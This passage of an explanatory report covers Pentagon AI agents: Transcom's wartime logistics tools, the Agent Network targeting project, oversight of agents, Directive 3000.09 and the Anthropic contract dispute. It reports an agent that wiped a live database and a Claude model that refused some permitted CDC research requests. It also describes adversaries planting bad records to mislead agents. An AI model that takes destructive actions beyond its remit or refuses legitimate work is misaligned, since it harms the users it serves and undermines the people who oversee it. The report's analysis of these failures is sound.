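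A cable that the tool wrongly discards is harder to catch. Suppose 200 cables arrive each day, ten of them contain a limit that matters, and the tool finds 95 percent of those. It then misses one every two days, or 19 over a 38-day campaign. If the adviser reads 20 discarded cables a day, he will find about two of the 19. He could estimate from this sample roughly how often the tool fails, but most of the missed limits would still surprise the planners. It would be safer to set the tool to include too much, since an irrelevant cable takes the adviser only a minute to read.

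### The 15-second morning summary

Reed could ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours. A bot used the aircraft and cargo data in Maven to produce a summary, including the number of late movements, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said a team of four or five people used to spend hours on this. If they spent three hours, the bot saved 12 to 15 hours of staff time a day.

The 15 seconds cover the writing but not any checking. An ordinary database query is well suited to counting late flights because it gets the same answer every time. A language model can turn the counts into prose and answer follow-up questions, but it can miscount if it does the adding itself. Samuelson didn't explain how the bot divided the work between the two.

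A bot that counts perfectly can still mislead if its data is incomplete. Suppose 200 flights were due and 12 were late, but one base lost its connection overnight, so the records of its 30 flights, eight of them late, never reached Maven. The bot would report four late flights out of 170, or 2.4 percent, when the true rate was 6 percent, and its report would omit the base with the most late flights.

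People compiling the figures by hand would probably notice that the base's numbers were missing, because they would be waiting for them. Reed might notice if he remembered the usual total. Otherwise, the people most likely to spot the error are at the base, and they don't see his briefing. Meanwhile, the command might not send help. Ordinary software could prevent this by listing every flight that was due and flagging those without a report.

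Choosing what to include is a harder problem. In 2025 Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted a C-130 squadron commander on the large amounts of data that crews exchange over newer communications links. He said that knowing which information matters, and when, "is the hardest" part. The general sees the morning summary first, after that choice has been made for him.

### Forecasting munitions and filling gaps in the data

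Another tool combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand, according to The Vanguard USA. Anticipating demand matters because resupply takes time. For example, if a base fires 40 missiles a day and a delivery takes seven days, it has to reorder when it has 280 left. If it starts firing 60 a day but still reorders at 280, it runs out in less than five days and has no missiles for more than two days until the delivery arrives.

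A forecast can also be too high. The pace of strikes fell sharply after the first day of the war, so a tool that projected that day's pace forward would have forecast a need for two to three times too many missiles. Unneeded missiles take up space on aircraft that could carry other cargo.

Other tools filled gaps in data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and watercraft near the fighting. This could mean that they found the missing numbers in other systems or that they estimated them. If a base had 900 tons of fuel yesterday, normally uses 150 a day and sends no report this morning, a reasonable estimate is 750 tons. But if the base sent no report because a missile hit its fuel tanks, that estimate would hide the loss. Estimates should therefore look different from reported figures on the screen.

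Old patterns were a poor guide in this war. Iranian attacks effectively shut down the logistics hub the Navy had relied on in the Middle East for 25 years, and commercial tankers cycling in and out of the area replaced it, a Military Sealift Command official said in Military Embedded Systems. The records are also uneven. In October the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes the military's supplies, was still trying to fix inconsistent practices that made its data hard to share, MeriTalk reported.

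### AI Hivemind and the airfields

The team used a Palantir product called AI Hivemind inside Maven. According to The Vanguard USA's account of Samuelson's interview, it orchestrates AI agents and retrains them. Orchestrating normally means one program splits a job among several agents, passes results between them and combines the answers. It is unclear from the account whether retraining means updating a model with new examples or just rewriting an agent's instructions. Either way, each change makes earlier checks on an agent out of date, as on GenAI.mil.

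The airfield assessment best fits this description. In July 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Samuelson said Transcom had used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the operation. The Vanguard USA relays this in one sentence that doesn't name the airfields, the criteria or the software, so it isn't certain that Hivemind directed these agents.

An invented case shows why several agents might help. Planners must move tankers out of Spain while still delivering 240 tons of fuel a day to other aircraft. Each tanker burns five tons an hour and must land with ten tons in reserve. One agent looks up runway records, another works out flight times, and a third searches the cables for permission to use each airfield.

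| | Spanish base | Field B | Field C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel at takeoff | 80 t | 80 t | 60 t (weak pavement) |
| Hours in the air | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Fuel burned | 30 t | 40 t | 30 t |
| Reserve | 10 t | 10 t | 10 t |
| Fuel left to give away | 40 t | 30 t | 20 t |
| Flights needed per day | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Combining the answers shows that field B is better than field C, although C is as close as the Spanish base and an agent that looked only at distance would choose it. But if the pavement record for C were ten years old and the owner had since rebuilt the runway, tankers could take off from C with a full load, and six flights a day would be enough. The software would still rank C last, and planners who saw only the top of the list would fly two extra missions a day without knowing why. A phone call to the airfield would correct the record, but planners might not think to make one.

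### What the planners decided

The Vanguard USA's sentence doesn't cover what planners did with the agents' assessments. The known decisions come from Reed, who told reporters on April 22 about rerouting aircraft and other assets through alternative ports and airfields, spreading out fuel storage, and adding transport and people in the region (DefenseScoop, *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*, 2026). He also worked out with Central Command's commander where supplies could come from.

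Reed said "'smart' systems of various kinds" had helped the command see what was going on, and develop options and decide faster. He didn't mention agents. He also said the command never plans around "a single point of success", so it would have looked for other airfields without any AI. At most, the agents made the search faster or perhaps found an airfield that people would have overlooked.

He was clearer about who makes the choice in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026). He said AI lets Transcom generate options sooner for the leader of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, "to consider". He also uses AI to predict where weather and rough seas will slow a shipment. By his account, the software shapes the proposals and a commander picks one. Foreign governments still have to approve any use of their airfields.

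### Agents, summarizers and dashboards

Samuelson and Vincent used the words "app", "bot" and "tool" loosely. The table sorts the publicly described tools by whether the software picks its next step without a new instruction from a person.

| Tool | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cable reader | Summarizer, perhaps an agent | It looked for relevant cables and wrote reports by itself |
| Morning summary | Summarizer | It answered a question from data already in Maven |
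| Munitions demand | Forecast | It predicted use from past use |
| Fuel and maintenance gaps | Data repair | It supplied missing values |
| Transcom data on Central Command's commander's dashboard | Dashboard | Shared links replaced slides and email |
| Airfield assessment | Agents, in Samuelson's reported words | It may not be among the 33 tools |

More than two dozen of the 33 tools have no public description, and Vincent's article calls them all "apps and dashboards", so it would be a mistake to report that Transcom built 33 agents in two weeks. Some of the simpler tools may have been as useful as the agents. A slide starts going out of date as soon as someone makes it, while a shared link shows Central Command the current number, though it passes on a wrong number just as quickly.

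### How far one official's account goes

Samuelson had supervised the work he described, and he spoke at a transport association's meeting in Texas about eight months after the war began. The Vanguard USA found no second independent report of the 33 apps and noted that DefenseScoop had not reported any independent check of the count or the time savings. Reed confirmed that Transcom used AI in the war but gave none of the figures.

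Samuelson also praised Palantir, calling Maven "the most powerful tool", and his team's work now depends on it. He said many details of the other tools are classified, which is reasonable because a list of the command's shortages would have helped Iran.

Samuelson's most informative figure was that about half of the 33 tools were still in use, which an official who wanted only to impress would have left out. A tool built in a day for one wartime problem can be worth having even if nobody needs it a month later. But continued use doesn't show that a tool is accurate. Transcom could have tested the morning summary with little effort by having the old team compile it by hand for a week and comparing the two versions. Samuelson described feedback from users but no such comparison.

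### Mistakes an enemy could cause

In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), Reed warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". He also said his command still faces problems including scarce data and flawed synthetic data (software-generated data that stands in for real records).

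Reed wants AI to randomize supply routes so that an enemy can't predict them, but this could make such errors harder to notice. At present, a dispatcher who sees a cargo plane headed for an unusual airfield may suspect a mistake and call someone. If unusual airfields become normal, a route based on a bad or planted record will look like all the others, and the dispatcher will need another way to spot it, such as a log of why the software chose each route.

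## Agent Network

Agent Network is the Pentagon's plan to supply AI agents centrally, through one network that several combatant commands share. The Pentagon launched it on June 25, 2026, and targeting is among its first uses. Transcom's analysts, by contrast, built their tools during a war for a single headquarters. Public information about Agent Network comes mostly from a strategy memo, a press release and one small supplier's marketing.

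### The seven projects of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated January 9. The department issued two related memos the same day, and Hegseth gave a speech on January 12, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth wanted the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven "pace-setting projects" whose speed the rest of the department was meant to match.

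| Project | Area | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop and try out agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
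| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", without further explanation |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Put AI models in the hands of three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work quickly and securely |

Each project was to have one accountable leader, who would show progress every month to the deputy secretary and Emil Michael. The units meant to use a project had to demonstrate it for the first time within six months, by July 9.

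Hegseth's measures of success mostly concern speed and use. The AI office had 30 days to define "deployment velocity" metrics for all seven projects, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Later funding was to depend mainly on figures for usage and "mission impact". Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and had Michael set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean getting a system to do what its makers intend.

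The Pentagon has good reason to hurry. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Washington Examiner that its access to such systems was "long overdue". Usage figures for Agent Network can mislead, as they can for GenAI.mil. A "mission impact" figure would help only if it counted harmful errors as well as hours saved.

### What the Pentagon launched

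The launch came two weeks before Hegseth's deadline. The AI office leads the project with Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Pacific and European Command were already trying Thunderforge. The release names Palantir and Lumbra, a start-up that makes software for directing agents, but doesn't explain how they divide the work.

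Agents would "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The software would start the process and commanders would join once there were options to review, a large change from the Maven demonstration of March 2026, in which a user started each step.

The release doesn't specify when the timing starts. Suppose a satellite photographs a harbor at 2:00, and the picture reaches the command's computers at 2:40. The agents need ten seconds to produce options, and an officer reads them until 2:50. If the staff used to spend an hour on the options, the whole process falls from 110 minutes to about 50, but the officer is still deciding from a picture that is 50 minutes old.

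MeriTalk reported that the network's first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials didn't define "predictive targeting", which could mean forecasting where a known missile launcher will drive next or proposing people and vehicles as targets before they have done anything hostile. The risk to bystanders is very different in the two cases.

Officials also want units to draw agents from the common network instead of building their own. A shared agent is easier to track than the 100,000 that staff made on GenAI.mil, and engineers can fix it once for everybody. However, an error in it would affect three commands at once.

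In the launch-day release, Cameron Stanley called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale". He gave no figures for users, agents or missions, and the release refers to testing "throughout development and fielding", so development was still under way. Agent Network was then at the announced stage, on the same scale used for the other systems.

### The wording in January and in June

In a January memo, Hegseth described the Agent Network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Campaign planning takes months, and execution includes the order to fire. The memo doesn't mention human approval.

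The June release concentrates on targeting and leaves out campaign planning. It adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

Both descriptions can be true of one system. Agents could draft the plan and match weapons to targets, a person could make the choice, and agents could then pass the approved order to a crew. All of the agents' steps are part of executing a kill chain. The January text also concerned what developers might try, while the June text describes a product to nervous readers. But the two differ on how far the agents may eventually go, and the department hasn't withdrawn the January text. In mid-September the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's project page still used the January wording, without the limit.

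The June sentence is also in the present tense, so it describes how the network works now without committing the department to keeping it that way. MeriTalk's account, in which people stay in "supervisory roles", sounds closer to a human on the loop than to one who must approve each step.

### What directing many agents involves

Aaron Brown and Michael Hiebert founded Lumbra in 2025. Brown is a former CIA operations officer and Army Ranger, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and Hiebert is a former special forces infantry officer. Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing*, reports that the company won a contract with an unnamed US intelligence agency two months after launching its platform, and that its agents were running on a top-secret network within six months. These claims come from the company. An undated job notice on Built In, *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform*, lists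 17 employees.

Its platform, LumbraOS, doesn't depend on any one company's language model. It has three parts: Nebula, which runs the agents and ties each claim they make to its source; StarChart, which links facts from different datasets; and Astrolabe, which tests and monitors the agents. A hypothetical night watch over a stretch of coast shows why a group of agents needs these functions.

1. Dividing the work. One agent reads ship tracks, another radio intercepts, another satellite pictures. Each gets its own tools and permissions, and a coordinating program decides when to call it.
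2. Merging the results. The picture agent reports four boats leaving a harbor at 2:10. The radio agent reports that "the flotilla" has sailed. The program has to work out that these are the same boats, or it will show the commander eight.
3. Tracing the claims. The summary states that two sources confirm the departure. If both reports go back to one intercepted call, there is only one source. Nebula's links would let an analyst discover this, provided that she opens them.
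4. Guarding secrets. The intercept is more secret than the picture. StarChart attaches sensitivity tags to the data it links, so that the system can keep a fact from users who lack the clearance for it.
5. Checking the agents. Astrolabe measures each agent before anyone deploys it and keeps evaluating it afterward. If the radio agent suddenly reports three times as many sailings, either the enemy has become busier or the agent has broken, and a person has to find out which.

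A link to a source shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. A claim that the Minab school was a Revolutionary Guard site would have linked correctly to the old database entry that listed it as one.

Lumbra promises "human oversight on every agent action" in its listing on AWS's online marketplace, *Nebula*. This probably means that the software logs each action for a person to review, because agents that scan continuously take thousands of actions an hour, too many for a person to approve individually.

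The company's job notices give more detail about the difficulties. Built In NYC's *Lumbra* lists work on test datasets, "graders" and failure analysis. This work is needed because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An engineer can't check the output against one correct text, so a second program or a person has to judge whether each version is acceptable.

### One development and three options

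Agents that scan reports continuously read mostly unimportant ones, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real alerts. Suppose the agents read 50,000 reports a day, and 20 of them describe something a commander should know about. The agents catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag half a percent of the unimportant reports, or about 250. Only 7 percent of their 269 alerts are real.

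The engineers could require a second sensor to agree before the system sends an alert. If that check keeps nine tenths of the real alerts and removes nine tenths of the false ones, 42 alerts remain, 17 real and 25 false, which is few enough for the commander's staff to read. However, the system would then miss three important events a day instead of one.

Without that check, software has to rank the 269. In this invented case, its top alert is the four boats, which in 90 minutes will be close enough to fire at an American supply ship. The commander sees three options: fighters that can strike in 18 minutes, a frigate's missiles in 22, and an armed drone in 35. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a similar comparison that the Pentagon has demonstrated on Palantir's platform, where a user weighs time to strike, distance and fuel.

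| Stage | From | To | What made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 50,000 reports | 269 alerts | Agents, with a threshold that engineers set |
| Ranking | 269 alerts | The four boats | Ranking software |
| Identification | Missile boats, or fishing boats of the same length | "Missile boats (likely)" | Image recognition |
| Search | 24 pairings of a weapon with an aircraft or ship | 9 that arrive in time with enough fuel | Ordinary calculation |
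| Short list | 9 pairings | The 3 fastest | A rule to sort by time |
| Decision | 3 options | 1 | The commander |

An unarmed patrol drone could have reached the boats in 12 minutes, and its crew would have needed ten more to tell whether they were missile boats or fishing boats. If they were missile boats, the fighters could then have struck at minute 40, with 50 minutes to spare. The 24 pairings don't include this option because the search covered only things that carry weapons. They also don't include turning the supply ship away.

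An experienced commander might ask for the drone anyway, but the screen shows her three ways to strike, and nobody has asked her whether to strike. The software has selected the targets in the ordinary sense, since it picked the boats out of 269 alerts, labeled them and left her to choose the weapon. The Pentagon's June statement is accurate only in the narrow sense that no weapon moves until she decides.

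A better screen would take a few seconds longer to use. It could always include options to look again and to hold fire. It could also show the image software's confidence level and the alerts ranked second and third.

### Sikka's argument about computation

A few days after the launch, Defense One contrasted the Pentagon's promises with a mathematical argument about what agents can do. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model cannot reliably carry out tasks above a certain complexity, and that a second agent cannot reliably check such tasks either. Vishal Sikka is a former chief technology officer of the German software company SAP, and his son, Varin Sikka, is at Stanford. Landymore notes in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

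A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the input has N tokens and the model represents each one by d numbers, it compares every token with every other and performs roughly N² × d operations to produce the next token. The number of operations depends on the length of the input, not its difficulty. The Sikkas gave a small model two 17-token prompts, one asking for an explanation of renewable energy and the other containing an algebra puzzle. The model performed about 109 billion operations for each.

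The Sikkas then use a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that a computer with more time can solve some problems it can't solve with less. Some tasks therefore need more steps than N² × d. They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that needs n³ steps or more, where n is the size of the problem and smaller than N. They count even a lucky correct answer as a hallucination.

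One argument against using agents to check other agents is based on finding the shortest route through a set of cities. To verify that a claimed tour of 20 cities is the shortest, a checker that tries every alternative would have to compare about 10¹⁷ tours. The second agent has the same limit on computation per token as the first, so it can't do this either.

#### Where the argument is weak

The bound applies to a single token. Each new token requires another round of computation, so a model that writes several pages of reasoning does far more than N² × d operations. The Sikkas reply that the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning is still much too small for many hard tasks, though they call this an intuition that they plan to analyze more rigorously.

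Some tasks that seem too big also fit within the limit on operations. The paper's second example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. The prompt must contain all 2n² numbers, so for n = 100, N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, while the multiplication takes about a million steps. Models do make mistakes in long multiplications, but a shortage of operations doesn't explain them.

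An agent can also call other software to do the hard part, then read the answer. For the 20-city problem, an exact method from 1962 is much faster than trying every tour. It needs about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 419 million, which a laptop finishes in seconds.

The model still has to call the program correctly. Twenty cities have 190 distances between them. If the model copies each distance into the request with 99.9 percent accuracy, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 17 percent. The program would then find the best tour for the wrong distances. It is safer to have the program fetch the distances from the database. Using tools moves the risk from the calculation to what the model reads and requests, which is also where the wrong fuel figure got into the invented Thunderforge plan.

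The Sikkas accept much of this. They write that several models working together can "obviously" do more than a single model, and they mention systems that combine models with stricter software as a remedy. One of their examples is Vishal Sikka's company, Vianai Systems, so he also has a commercial interest in the remedy.

#### What remains for Agent Network

Agent Network can't rely on language models for everything. To find connections among 50,000 reports by comparing each with every other, a model would have to consider 1.25 billion pairs, which would take about 40 years at one second per pair. Ordinary software has to group the reports by place and time first. The model then looks for connections only within each group, so it misses any between reports in different groups. Assigning many weapons to many targets at once is also a job for optimization software, probably of the kind that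 produced the fastest results in the Air Force's DASH trials. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which parts of Agent Network use language models.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), which appeared five months before the Sikkas' paper, puts the opposite emphasis in its title. Rare errors are acceptable for most uses, but an enemy looks for inputs that make the software fail and supplies more of them, so an error that is rare in testing can become common in a war.

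Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and he warned against underestimating them. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database, and said the danger was a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Pashkov edits a publication about agents and has reason to be enthusiastic. His account of their speed is still compatible with the Sikkas' theorem, because an agent can finish weeks of ordinary reading in an afternoon and still fail at a task that needs exhaustive search.

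### What followed the launch

Published coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to mention any demonstration, delivery, exercise or congressional question that concerned Agent Network by name. Hegseth ordered monthly demonstrations for the deputy secretary, so some have probably taken place, but the department hasn't published their results. Lumbra raised $25 million in November, and Wheatley's report on the funding lists the project among the company's successes but adds nothing about its progress.

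Agent Network's funding is also hard to trace. The Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for command-and-control software and support in fiscal 2027, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, according to PubK's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* summary of a DefenseScoop report. The summary lists no separate amount for Agent Network. The project may draw on Maven's budget, since both use Palantir's software, or on the AI office's general funds. Either arrangement would make it hard for members of Congress to find out what the agents cost.

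It is also unclear who the project's one accountable leader is. In September the AI office's website listed directors for Maven and for the War Data Platform, the department's shared data system, but not for Agent Network. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-ranking official, oversaw all seven projects, and Davey Gibian ran the warfighting area. After the site's November redesign removed that list, Vincent reported that experts were urging the office to share as much with the public as it used to.

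#### The promise of rigorous testing

In its June release, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". So far it hasn't published a test plan, the name of a tester, an error rate or a condition under which it would switch the agents off. The promise also fits poorly with Hegseth's instruction to treat testing rules as possible blockers.

Army Cyber Command has been more open about how its staff check their own agents, an effort that began in April with a few roles such as data engineer, according to MeriTalk. But it hasn't published scores either.

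Agent Network would be easier to test than a campaign plan. An evaluator could replay a month of old reports in which analysts have already marked the important events, and plant a few more. The evaluator could then count how many events the agents find, how many false alarms they raise, and how often their short list omits the best option. Astrolabe's benchmarks may already do part of this for Lumbra's agents, though not independently.

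The agents would need repeated testing because Hegseth also wants new AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and each replacement could change what the agents notice. If the old model found 95 of 100 marked events and the new one finds 92, the difference could easily be chance, and evaluators would need many more marked events to tell whether the new model is worse. If preparing and grading those events takes longer than 30 days, evaluators will still be testing one model when the next one is due.

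## Contract terms and rules on human oversight

The Pentagon promised in a press release that commanders will stay in charge of Agent Network. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, its contracts with AI companies and acts of Congress are harder to drop than that promise, but most of them concern weapons that fire without a person's approval. Very little in them covers software that drafts options or ranks targets, which is what most of the systems tried so far do.

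### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular ship is semi-autonomous, even though software steers it.

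Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision left "appropriate" undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. According to the Center for a New American Security (2023), a Washington research institute, the phrase had been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been significant.

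A commander could send ten armed drones over a patch of desert for an hour, with instructions to attack any air-defense radar that switches on. Nobody would pick the individual radars, but the commander would have judged that only enemy radars would be in the area during that hour and that the drones could recognize the signal. American diplomats have argued that human judgment over force doesn't require manual control of the weapon, and on that view the commander's judgment could be enough.

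The directive also sets conditions that officials can check. The Department of War's 2023 summary lists realistic testing and compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defenses against incoming attacks, such as Phalanx, don't need the review. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

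### Why planning software may fall outside

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive also binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA.

In the invented example of the four boats, software singled out the boats and the commander chose a weapon. If she chose the frigate's missiles, the directive would treat them as semi-autonomous weapons and wouldn't require a senior review. The agents and the ranking software run on a server and don't fire anything, so they probably aren't a weapon system. The directive wouldn't cover an unarmed drone sent to photograph the boats either.

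The directive lists cueing targets to an operator and prioritizing them among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon can perform, so a lawyer could argue that ranking software wired directly to a launcher is part of the weapon. The argument is weaker for a platform like Maven, which passes an order to a crew that then launches. Even if the argument succeeded, the software would only fall into the semi-autonomous category, which needs no senior review.

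The law of war applies whatever software a staff uses. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles cover more than weapons. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, according to WBUR. Traceability would mean that an auditor can reconstruct how an agent arrived at a short list, and governability that staff can switch the agent off. The principles carry no penalties, and their standing is uncertain. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy has a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which reinterprets "responsible AI", the department's shorthand for the principles. Heather Roff, the principles' main author, told WBUR that the word "equitable" had become contentious and that the strategy avoided it. She said the principle concerned mathematical bias, such as software that keeps favoring one kind of answer without its users noticing.

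### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

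Doctrine tells officers how to fight but doesn't authorize anyone to buy a weapon, so the chapter is better evidence of where the military is heading than of what it is allowed to do. The chapter uses "human in the loop" to mean a person who *initiates* an action, whereas the phrase normally means a person who must *approve* one. If preparing options counts as an action, Agent Network already resembles the future the chapter describes.

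The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It didn't explain which decisions are critical or who decides that.

A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or not released the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the definitions without rewriting them, amid disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

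### The contracts of mid-2025

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the companies may have received much less. The office said the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows" in a variety of mission areas. The term could mean software that files travel claims or drafts courses of action.

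Some of Anthropic's terms are public because the company later sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a two-year agreement to integrate AI across the Pentagon. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set the limits, but the order lists among the undisputed facts that language models can diverge from their makers' goals, and that this risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little or no supervision.

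Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

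### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language by email.

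Two events in January hardened the positions. On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The other event was a dispute over the raid that captured Venezuela's president. Steven Levy of WIRED told WBUR that people at Palantir believed Anthropic had misgivings about Claude's use in the raid and apparently told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies this account.

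Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

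Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the label the same day and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The war with Iran began the next morning, and US forces reportedly kept using Claude inside Maven.

Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3 under two laws. Anthropic sued on March 9, over one law in a federal court in California and over the other in the D.C. Circuit appeals court. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

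### Anthropic's case for its two limits

Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly technical. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the military's expertise. In an interview excerpted by WBUR, he also argued that if an army of drones can choose whom to shoot, no soldiers are left to make that choice, and that nobody has settled who would supervise the drones.

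Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance because lawmakers had written the existing rules before AI changed what a government could do with the data it holds. The company also warned that Claude might collect more data about Americans than the user intended.

Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. He refused to drop the two limits because, the company said, doing so would contradict its founding purpose.

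### The Pentagon's case for any lawful use

Hegseth held that elected and appointed officials, bound by law, should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. The department also denied wanting either use that Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD.

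The department worried that a model might refuse requests during an operation. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the agency had not been using the version for national security users. But the government argued that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Joel Thayer made a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a critical supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

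Michael gave the most concrete version in November. He said Anthropic's terms prevented the department's suppliers, which include weapons makers, from using Claude for weapons development or battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that quotes his CNBC interview. That description is broader than the two limits in the court record. Michael may have meant Anthropic's commercial terms or an earlier version of the military ones. Claude had already been running inside Maven, a battle-management platform.

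#### Where the two cases meet

Even if the Pentagon wants neither use, it could have practical as well as principled reasons to refuse the two limits, because their wording could cause disputes. Suppose software defends a base by shooting down drones without waiting for approval, and a piloted aircraft flies the same path. The department might call the system a supervised defense, while Anthropic might call it lethal autonomous warfare. Under the limits Anthropic wanted, Anthropic's interpretation would prevail, and commanders would have to plan around it.

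"Any lawful use" is also a loose limit. No US statute generally bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy the department can revise on its own. A weapon that passes the department's review would normally be lawful to use. Anthropic's surveillance argument has a similar strength and weakness. The law may have fallen behind, but a contract with one company is a poor substitute for a new law, since the department can buy from another company.

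### What the courts decided

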